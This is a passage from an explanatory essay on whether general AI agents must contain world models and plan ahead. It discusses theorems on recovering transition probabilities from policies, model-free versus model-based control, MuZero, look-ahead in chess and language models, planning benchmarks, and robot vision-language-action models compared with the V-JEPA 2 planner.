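| Goal depth n | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | no useful limit |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The guarantee is weak at depth 5, where the estimate could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. At depth 501, the policy of an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one is still enough to estimate the probability to within 0.10.

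The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose that pressing a switch restarts a stopped machine with probability 0.7, and we want to infer that number from a robot's policy. The robot raises one arm and then presses the switch ten times. It succeeds if it raised its left arm and the machine restarts at most k times, or if it raised its right arm and the machine restarts more than k times. The robot can't influence how many presses work, so its best choice is to raise the arm that matches the more likely result.

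The chance of at most six restarts is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. The best possible robot therefore raises its right arm for every k up to 6 and its left arm from k = 7 onwards. Switching at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7. We don't need to watch the robot press anything, because we only need the policy's first action under each goal.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would change arms at the same point, since it may choose the less likely result only if that result is at least 90% as likely as the other. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could change anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8, so the estimate would be less precise. Ten presses make a goal of depth 21, because each press adds two sub-goals (pressing the switch and getting the required result). Deeper goals allow more presses and therefore more precise estimates.

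*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gets similar information from simpler choices. Suppose the switch works 20% of the time, and the robot can aim either for one restart or for a run of failures. Seven failures in a row have a 21% chance and eight have a 17% chance, so the best possible robot aims for failures when it needs seven and for a restart when it would need eight. From that change, an observer can infer that the switch works between 18.8% and 20.3% of the time.

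### Goals that end after one step

An agent with only immediate goals does not need a world model. Suppose one button turns on a lamp with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. An agent that has to light the lamp at the next step only needs to know which button is more likely to work, because it would press the same one if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1.

Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every immediate goal even though nothing about the size of any transition probability can be inferred from it. The same policy would be optimal if all actions had identical effects. The assistant on the full server could therefore be perfect at freeing 40 gigabytes with its next command without having learned what happens to the database afterwards.

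### How much the theorem asks of an agent

Someone who watches the assistant free disk space on a thousand ordinary servers has seen it pursue one goal in familiar conditions. The theorem assumes success, measured against the best possible agent, on every goal up to a given depth. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof uses only a small set of these goals. But they are odd goals, such as getting at most seven restarts from ten presses, and nobody would check them when judging whether behaviour looks normal. Plausible behaviour therefore does not meet the theorem's assumption, so the theorem does not refute premise 1 for systems that only behave plausibly.

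Even a system that meets the assumption may miss rare outcomes. Suppose a command ruins a database once in 100 uses. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 51, the formula allows an error of 0.021. This is larger than the 0.01 probability of ruin, so the agent could act as though the command never ruins a database. The allowed error falls below 0.01 only when the depth exceeds about 220.

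The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. That assumption fails on the server if the assistant can delete the only copy of a database, since no agent could achieve a goal that requires deleting that copy ten times. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible actions, for which correct predictions matter most.

Richens and colleagues tested agents that break the theorem's main assumption. They trained the agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. But the researchers could still estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

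All these agents were planners that had built an explicit world model from their experience. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one, even when the agent is imperfect. It is not evidence that an agent built without a model acquires one.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that the main assumption is unrealistic for very deep goals. They consider agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. If such an agent is suboptimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which the agent exceeds that rate. For example, if an agent is 5% less likely than an optimal agent to complete a step, and a goal requires that step 100 times, its chance of success is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the optimal agent's.

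Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. They show that if the agent does well on a set of goals that depend only on that transition, its choices accurately reveal the transition's probability, even if the agent is wrong about other things. In a maze of 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at transitions that met this standard, and a pen and paper at transitions that did not. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops when it had to use the pen and paper. The test has limited use for finding out what an unfamiliar agent knows, because researchers need the true probability, or a good estimate, to decide whether a transition meets the standard.

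They also prove that, when an agent does badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which its behaviour would be good. For example, deleting "old_backup" would make sense if nothing used the folder. An observer who infers the assistant's beliefs from its behaviour can therefore credit it with a coherent but false model of the server.

### Chance and hidden facts

The original theorem excludes agents that act partly at random. Cifuentes extends it to these agents, provided their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose between two incompatible goals by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best possible agent, yet an observer could learn nothing from its choices.

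Cifuentes also extends the theorem to environments that the agent can see only in part, but this result is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. The agent has no time limit, so after its first action it can do as well as possible by moving at random until it reaches the right state. It only has to know which of two results is more likely. If the goals referred only to what the agent could see, an agent that always saw the same thing could achieve them optimally without knowing anything about the underlying environment.

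In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) uses bets on what an agent will observe. Suppose an agent bets on whether a command will produce a certain output. It should bet "yes" whether it thinks the probability is 60% or 99%, so the bet alone doesn't reveal its estimate. A tester can narrow the estimate down by having the agent choose between that bet and lotteries with different known odds. An agent that prefers the bet to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one puts the probability between 70% and 80%.

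The agent in Nayebi's proof only needs to do well on average, and it may act partly at random. If it chooses between the command and each of K lotteries, with an average failure rate of d, the average squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most 2d + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average failure rate of 1%, the bound is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15.

Nayebi proves a related result about memory. Suppose the assistant works on two servers whose screens look identical, but on one of them it read sixty commands ago that "old_backup" holds live files. If its memory is the same in both cases, it will make the same bet about what deletion would do, and that bet will be wrong on one of the servers. To do well on both, the assistant must remember what it read.

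These results depend on which bets the agent has to make. According to Nayebi, no theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish situations that its goals never test. An assistant tested only on ordinary servers can score well without learning about links.

### What a policy can contain

The conference version of the paper by Richens and colleagues is titled *General agents need world models* (2025). "Contain" describes the theorem better than "need", though it can also overstate it. The theorem shows that someone can calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the agent uses them to plan.

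A lookup table can give the right actions without predicting their outcomes. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. If the proof requires about 50 choices to estimate each probability, a table with 100,000 entries could store the right first action for every choice. Anyone could work out the probabilities from this table, even though it only supplies stored answers. As with Block's conversation machine, the knowledge came from whoever filled it in.

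A table that covered every goal would, like Block's, be too large to build, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes. Even an agent that works out its answers, though, need not calculate the probability of any outcome. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that in proofs of this kind the world model comes from querying the agent's policy about many different tasks. The information may be spread across the answers, and the agent may never combine it to make a single choice.

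Nayebi shows that the recovered model covers interventions, but, as in the example of the drifting boat, it generally does not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. Suppose two buttons each light a lamp half the time. They might always work on the same occasions, or one might work exactly when the other would fail. Each button's probability is the same either way, so an agent that pressed one button and got no light can't tell from the probabilities whether the other would have worked.

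Richens and colleagues discuss an earlier proof, by Richens and Everitt, that an agent must have learned a causal model if it adapts well to enough changes in its environment. Adapting to these changes requires more knowledge than adapting to changes in the goal. Suppose a full disk and a slow database always occur together. An agent can plan well in that environment by knowing how its actions affect both, without knowing whether the full disk slows the database or the database fills the disk. If someone then moves the database to another disk, the agent needs to know which causes which.

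None of these proofs depends on how the agent learned its policy. The theorem would apply to a clone trained only on recordings of administrators if the clone succeeded at enough deep goals. It would also apply to a language model trained to predict one token at a time, because the result about immediate goals concerns what an agent has to achieve, not how often it is scored during training. This supports Sutskever's claim that good enough prediction requires a model of what produced the data, but only for a system that has reached the required level of success. The theorem does not show whether a system can reach that level through imitation.

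Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and they see this as a reason to build explicit world models, as LeCun proposes. This is a reasonable engineering argument, since a developer who can't avoid the problem of learning a model might as well tackle it directly. But the theorem also weakens part of LeCun's case, because the policy of a system that goes straight from situations to actions may contain the information needed to predict a result, even if the system has no step at which it imagines one.

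### Robots and fielders that react

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* that robots did not need internal models to behave intelligently. He built his robots in layers, each linking sensing directly to movement. One layer kept a robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. As Richens and colleagues summarise his view, the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a chair doesn't need a stored description of its position, which would be wrong as soon as somebody moved the chair.

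Brooks's approach works best when a mistake shows up quickly and the robot can correct it. A fielder in a ball game is a good example. Suppose a ball is falling and the fielder is looking up at it at an angle of 45 degrees. The ball is then as far above eye level as the fielder is from the spot directly beneath it. If the fielder runs to keep the angle at 45 degrees, they will be 20 metres from that spot when the ball is 20 metres above eye level, and two metres away when it is two metres above, so they will arrive at the same time as the ball.

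A fielder can catch a ball by running so that the angle of their gaze to it stays constant, a method psychologists call the gaze heuristic. The fielder never has to work out where the ball will land. If a gust of wind moves the ball, the angle changes and the fielder adjusts. A prediction made when the batter hit the ball would not have accounted for the gust.

The fielder cannot tell in advance from the rule whether the catch is possible. Suppose the fielder can either run in for the catch or stay back and stop the ball after it bounces. Running in is a mistake if the ball will land too far away, and by the time the angle starts to change too quickly, it may be too late to stay back. The fielder therefore needs some estimate of the chance of a catch, or at least a learned cue that serves as an estimate. Richens and colleagues use the same kind of choice between incompatible goals in their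 proof.

To some extent, the assistant can use the server itself in place of a model of it. Checking the open files doesn't show what deleting "old_backup" would do, because the deletion hasn't happened yet. But the assistant could rename the folder, see whether any program fails, and change the name back. A trial like this can replace a prediction if the assistant can undo the action and a brief failure does no lasting harm. The assistant needs some idea of the consequences to know that those conditions hold.

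Richens and colleagues grant that the success of model-free agents at many kinds of tasks has largely supported Brooks's view. They add that such agents may have learned models that nobody built into them. Brooks's robots could move sensibly around a building without an explicit model, but this does not show that a policy that achieves many complicated goals lacks the information a model would provide.

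### Stored values and a changed goal

Reinforcement learning offers another way to act without predicting outcomes. In *model-free control*, a system stores an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and picks the action with the highest estimate. *Model-based control* instead uses a model to predict the result of each action and how good that result would be.

A stored value is a kind of prediction, but only of a total. If deleting a folder has a value of 8, the system cannot tell from that number whether it comes from free space, a satisfied user or a faster database. Having a stored value therefore does not satisfy premise 2, which requires a system to predict what its action would cause.

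The difference matters when the goal changes. Suppose a delivery robot starts each trip in a lobby, where the left corridor leads to rooms A and B and the right corridor leads to rooms C and D. A delivery to A earns 8 points, a delivery to C earns 3, and deliveries to B or D earn nothing. After enough practice, the robot has stored a value of 8 for turning left and 3 for turning right.

Then the people in room A move out, so deliveries there earn nothing. A robot with a model can work out that turning left now leads to 0 points at best and turning right leads to 3, so it turns right on its next trip. A robot with only stored values still has a value of 8 for turning left. Suppose that after each action, it moves the action's stored value halfway towards what it finds next, either a reward or the best stored value in the new place.

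| Trip | Value of turning left | Value of turning right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | Left |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | Left |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | Left |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Left |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 | Right |

The first trip doesn't change the value of turning left, because the robot compares that value with the old value of room A and corrects room A's value only after it gets there. The robot makes four useless trips before it turns right. Psychologists use a similar change, making a food unwanted, to test whether an animal acts on the expected result or out of habit.

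Telling this robot that room A is empty doesn't help, because its stored value for turning left doesn't record that the 8 points came from room A. Someone could reset the value by hand, but they would have to work out the consequences themselves. Otherwise, the robot has to learn from useless trips to the room. A system that learned this way on a real server might delete several live databases before it stopped.

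Stored values also have advantages. The robot can act at once, without first working out a route room by room, and it avoids the errors that build up when a system bases each prediction on the previous one. If the rewards and corridors never change, looking ahead would not give it a better route.

The robot could handle changing goals by storing separate values for each goal. For each of the four rooms, it could record the chance of getting there after turning left and after turning right. When room A emptied, it could switch from the values for A to those for C. But the robot would then have stored where each turn can lead. If it records the chance of reaching each next place after each move throughout the building, those chances are the transition probabilities, so it has learned a world model in the form of stored values.

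A robot with one delivery route, a fielder running towards a ball and an assistant that clears ordinary disks can all succeed without predicting what their actions will cause, as long as their cues and habits suit the job. But as a system succeeds at more goals that take many steps to reach, its policy must contain more of the information in a world model. For premise 3 to hold, an agent must also choose its actions by predicting their outcomes. The theorems do not establish this, because a policy can contain the information without the agent predicting anything when it chooses.

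## Choosing actions by looking ahead

A system is planning only if it chooses its actions by comparing the predicted outcomes of several candidates, which it can do without writing anything down. If someone asks the assistant for a plan before it touches the full server, it might write that it will list the largest folders, delete old backups and then confirm that there is enough space. But it may have learned the order of these steps from thousands of similar guides. A system can write a sensible schedule without comparing anything, as the language model behind Smallville did.

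### A program that searches

The designers of *MuZero*, a game-playing program, built the comparison in. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, did not give MuZero the rules of the games. It learned three functions from play:

- The *representation* function turns what MuZero has seen, such as the current board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
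- The *dynamics* function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction* function takes a hidden state and gives each possible next action a probability (the policy) and the position a value, which estimates how the game will turn out.

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of predicted futures from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of moves already in the tree and adds one more with the dynamics function. It then evaluates the result and updates the average value of every move along the line. More simulations go to moves that the policy favours or that have turned out well so far. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero picks a move with a probability that depends on how many simulations tried it.

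Suppose MuZero first estimates a value of 0.6 for move A and 0.5 for move B. The next simulation adds the opponent's reply to A, and the position after that reply has a value of only 0.1. The average for A drops to 0.35, so the search turns to B unless the policy strongly favours A. MuZero rejects A because of what it predicts will happen afterwards.

The researchers trained the three functions to predict rewards, values and the search's choices up to five steps ahead, but did not require the hidden state to describe the board. MuZero can therefore predict that a move loses without predicting what the board will look like, so its model is narrower than a world model that predicts the next state. This is enough for planning towards the goal it was trained on, but the hidden states might lack the information needed for a different goal, such as losing as many pieces as possible.

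MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In Go, its learned model worked as well as the real rules even in searches of ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than those used in training. Extra search helped much less in the Atari games, which MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which means following its policy without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had already learned what search would add, because it was trained towards the moves that search selected. An agent may therefore need to plan only while it is learning.

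### Chess without a search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess by learning from another program's search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters on these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning for each legal move, and the program picks the move with the highest estimate without exploring any replies.

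The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions were in the training data. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more severely and, unlike people, don't resign when they are losing badly.

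The network compares candidate moves only by a single number, the estimated chance of winning, which doesn't specify how the game would be won. When the network is far ahead, many moves have a winning chance close to 100%, whether they force checkmate in three moves or in five. It may therefore start on one winning line, switch to another on the next move and never finish the game. The researchers had to use Stockfish to choose among such moves.

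Searching also makes a strong network stronger. In the researchers' tournament, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine, had a rating of 2292 on its own, while the full engine, with 400 simulations per move, had a rating of 2858. With a gap that large, the stronger player should win about 96% of the points.

### Future moves inside a chess network

A network that runs without a search program might still look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's policy network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the rook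 has not moved there yet.

To test this, the researchers changed one piece in each puzzle so that the solution no longer worked, ran the network on the changed board, and copied its activity for a single square into a run on the original board. When they copied the destination of White's second move, the average effect was large enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential other square, excluding the changed square and the destination of the first move, would have reduced it only to 37%. A probe also identified White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random settings.

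Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which planning requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied puzzles where Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Disrupting Leela's activity for the follow-up move in one line often made it more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it compares the two moves by where they lead. But Cruz cautions that these methods cannot show whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

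Even a network that looks ahead correctly may not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, it had the right move partway through but finally chose another. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. When the researchers gave the network the positions after both moves, it rated the one after the correct move higher in 97% of cases.

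Most of these solutions involve a sacrifice, but the network's last layers favour safer moves, which probably works well in ordinary games. When the researchers edited the network's activity to put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 more than before but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The full engine could also find the right moves if it searched for long enough.

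Premise 3 requires an agent to base its choices on its predictions, but Leela's network can represent where a move leads and still choose another move out of something like habit.

### Preparing a rhyme

Language models write one token at a time, but they may prepare later words in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their company, Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ends with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, its activity encoded possible rhyme words. When the researchers suppressed one of these encodings and added another, the model ended the line differently. The same edit made at other positions had no effect.

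The model had therefore settled on an ending early, but it might still have written the rest of the line without preparing for that ending. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, requiring the encoding of a future word to also influence the words that lead up to it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must put "an" before it, not "a". Some models met this standard in such simple cases, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead in couplets.

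*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this on the Qwen-3 models. When the researchers strengthened the encoding of a new rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models often switched to that rhyme. The researchers then removed the edit and had the models finish the second line from the words they had written before the new rhyme. If those words had prepared for the new rhyme, the models should have used it again, but they returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used only couplets that the models had rhymed successfully, but it suggests that the new rhyme did little to shape the words before it.

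A probe can make planning look more common than it is. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore counts a position in the text as a site of planning only if replacing the model's activity there with activity from a different rhyme substantially redirects the line. Even then, the model has only chosen a target and perhaps written towards it. The experiments do not show it comparing how several possible lines would turn out.

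### Planning problems with checkable answers

In a standard planning problem, the solver receives a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with their exact conditions and effects. It has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and a program can check the answer. In Blocksworld, for example, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time.

Early language models did badly at this. They could not reliably solve even the Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, a widely used set of such problems, although these tasks have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Replacing the names of the actions and objects with unrelated ones makes no difference to a *classical planner*, a program that searches using only the formal conditions and effects. When researchers did this, some early language models failed every problem, apparently because they had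 relied on what words such as "stack" usually mean.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a much harder test with 360 new problems of eight types. Some had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The language models could not use tools, and each classical planner had up to 30 minutes per problem.

| Problems solved out of 360 | Normal names | Random strings as names |
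|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The general claim that language models cannot produce valid plans is therefore out of date. Familiarity might explain some of Gemini's success with the random names, because its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight types of problem from their structure. But it never recognised the other four types, and it solved only seven fewer of those problems with random names than with normal ones.

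A valid plan doesn't show how the model found it. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works and doesn't require comparing alternatives. Looking ahead is harder to avoid in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, because a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. But Gemini also trailed the classical planners on a simple task about carrying passengers in a lift, so the need to look ahead doesn't explain all the differences.

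The classical planners also used far less computing power, often solving a problem within seconds on a single processor core. Both kinds of solver received a complete description of what every action does, but an assistant on a real server has to find some of that out for itself.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark by the nonprofit ARC Prize, tests whether a system can work out what its actions do. It consists of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper on it.

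By September, the best score was far higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the *harness*, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the code that wraps around a language model and controls how it is called. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

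OpenAI had already found that these features mattered. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. With both features turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's earlier model, solved all six levels.

Comparisons between models can mislead if they mix the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both with the standard harness. ARC Prize uses that harness to compare models from different companies, and believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it.

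The gap suggests that Astra's main difficulty with the standard harness was retaining what it had worked out. With OpenAI's features, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the standard harness with the maximum effort. The network that lost track of the taxi despite having a good map of Manhattan had a similar problem.

With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A system that solved levels by trying one action after another in the game would probably need many more. Astra must have worked out much of what its actions would do before taking them, or guessed very well from similar games. The games are simpler than most real situations, because the same action in the same state always has the same result.

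### Whether written reasoning is a search

Current language models often write out long reasoning before they act, and researchers disagree about whether this amounts to planning. In his slides, LeCun classes today's language-model agents as unable to imagine the effects of their actions. Sandmann and colleagues, citing François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, describe a reasoning model as guiding a search through possible chains of thought. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of chains that led to correct answers.

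Written reasoning counts as planning only if it includes at least two possible actions and a predicted outcome for each, and the choice depends on those predictions. A search through chains of thought may not meet this standard, because the model might consider three ways to solve an equation without predicting what any action would do.

Reasoning about the full server could easily include all of this. The assistant might write that deleting "old_backup" would take the database offline, while deleting last year's logs would free nearly as much space safely, and then delete the logs. It matters little that these predictions are sentences and MuZero's are lists of numbers. LeCun wants predictions to leave out unpredictable detail, and "the database would lose its files" does that well. Words may be too coarse, though, for predicting how a stack of plates will move when a robot pulls one out.

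It is harder to tell whether the choice depends on what the model wrote. MuZero picks a move by counting simulations, so its search must affect the choice. A language model, however, doesn't have to follow the comparison it writes. It might have deleted the logs anyway, and the comparison might only be a justification written beforehand. The predictions can also be wrong, as the Qwen models' sometimes were.

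Astra's behaviour was less ambiguous when ARC Prize tested it in a third harness, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs to find routes, model the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened in the game. It also wrote models of other games and search algorithms to use with them. A search program of this kind compares predicted outcomes, although Astra and its code do the planning together.

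With ordinary written reasoning, a tester could edit the predictions and see whether the action changes. Suppose the tester swaps the two outcomes, so the text now says that deleting the logs would take the database offline and deleting "old_backup" would be harmless. If the assistant then deletes "old_backup", its choice depends on the written predictions. If it still deletes the logs, it may have ignored the predictions or noticed that they were false. The tester would get a clearer answer by using two unfamiliar commands whose effects the assistant could know only from the text.

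## Robots that copy and robots that plan

Engineers build robots using both designs that LeCun describes. Some go straight from a camera image to a movement, and others predict the results of several possible movements and choose one. Researchers have tried both on similar tasks, such as picking up a cup and putting it down somewhere else.

### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images, the position of the robot's arm and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs a short series of motor commands. Engineers start with a network already trained on pictures and text, then train it by behaviour cloning on recordings of people steering a robot through tasks. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the earlier training gives the network a good deal of information about objects and words,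 but the recorded actions are its only training signal about physics.

Many of these models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. However, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests models on the tasks they trained on. The instructions, objects and surroundings are the same, and the starting positions differ by amounts a person can hardly see.

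### Moving the salad dressing

*LIBERO-PRO* therefore changes the tasks after training. In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot fetched the salad dressing anyway. Two of the three models tested, OpenVLA and π0, always failed when an object had moved more than a short distance from its usual place.

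Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured the effects of seven kinds of change on ten models. These are some of the success rates:

| Change after training | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| New background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Reworded instruction | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Objects added or moved | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
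| Arm starts in another pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Camera moved | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |

The figures for added and moved objects combine two changes with different effects. Several models did nearly as well with extra objects on the table, but much worse when the object they had to pick up was in a new place. They had learned to ignore the extra objects, but apparently also to reach for a familiar position.

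OpenVLA-OFT seems to cope well with reworded instructions, possibly because it hardly uses them. On one group of LIBERO tasks, it did about as well with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the models still tended to go for the original object. If the scene already reveals the task in training, a network can match every demonstration without using the instruction. The cloned driver that braked because its brake light was on had learned a similar shortcut.

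The models failed almost completely when the researchers blacked out every camera, so they were not just replaying recorded movements without using what the cameras showed. When the researchers blacked out only the camera pointed at the scene and left the one on the robot's wrist working, three of the models still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time.

Moving the camera also causes a problem that has little to do with memorised movements. If the camera moves to the other side of the table, an object on the left of the picture is to the robot's right, so the same picture requires a different movement. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses its movements relative to the camera's view and succeeded 69.7% of the time with a moved camera.

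Better training has helped too. π0.5, the successor to π0, learned from more varied data and succeeds 85.7% of the time across all the changes in *LIBERO-Plus*, compared with 53.6% for π0, according to *Faster-WAM* (2026). But when *LIBERO-PRO* moved the objects in another group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded only 38% of the time, though the other two models never did. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), which introduces a later test, still describes an unstable connection between what these models see and read and how they move.

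These results show that a score on familiar tasks can reveal little, but they are only indirect evidence about whether a robot understands the consequences of its actions. A robot that reaches for the place where the bottle used to be is wrong about where the bottle is now, and a planner with the same mistaken belief would reach there too, because it would predict a successful grasp. The improvement from π0 to π0.5 also suggests that much of the fragility comes from narrow training, and that a robot can become more reliable without comparing predicted outcomes.

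### Planning with a learned model

V-JEPA 2 is a planner in the sense used so far. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, trained it in two stages at Meta.

In the first stage, a network learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers hid parts of each clip, and the network had to predict an encoding of the hidden parts rather than their exact pixels. This let it ignore unpredictable detail, as LeCun wants a world model to do. However, the videos included no record of anyone's actions, so the network could not learn from them what a particular motor command would do.

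In the second stage, the researchers kept that network fixed and trained another one on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, including both failed and successful attempts. This second network predicts the next encoding from the current one and an action. An action is seven numbers that describe how the gripper should move, turn, and open or close.

The robot receives its goal as a photograph and chooses each action as follows:

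1. It encodes the current camera image and the goal photograph.
2. It draws 800 candidate actions at random.
3. It predicts the encoding that would follow each candidate.
4. It scores each candidate by how far its predicted encoding is from the encoding of the goal.
5. It draws new candidates close to the best ones and scores those, for ten rounds in all.
6. It carries out the action it has settled on, takes a new picture and starts again.

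An encoding consists of about 360,000 numbers, but this example of the scoring uses only two. Suppose the goal's encoding is (4, 1). If the robot predicts that one action will lead to (3, 1), that outcome's distance from the goal is 1 + 0 = 1. If it predicts that another will lead to (1, 2), the distance is 3 + 1 = 4, so the robot ranks the first action higher.

The method can also score whole sequences of actions, but in these tests the robot looked only one action ahead. This causes trouble when the robot must first move away from its goal. If the photograph shows a cup at the far end of the table, the arm has to reach the cup before it can move it there, and that first movement may not make the scene look any more like the photograph. For such tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination,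 so the robot planned its movements but not the order of the steps.

### How the planner compared with a copier

Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with Octo, a vision-language-action model that can also take a photograph as its goal. They tested both on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the planner's training recordings. Each figure below is an average over 20 attempts.

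| Task | Octo (copies) | V-JEPA 2 (plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

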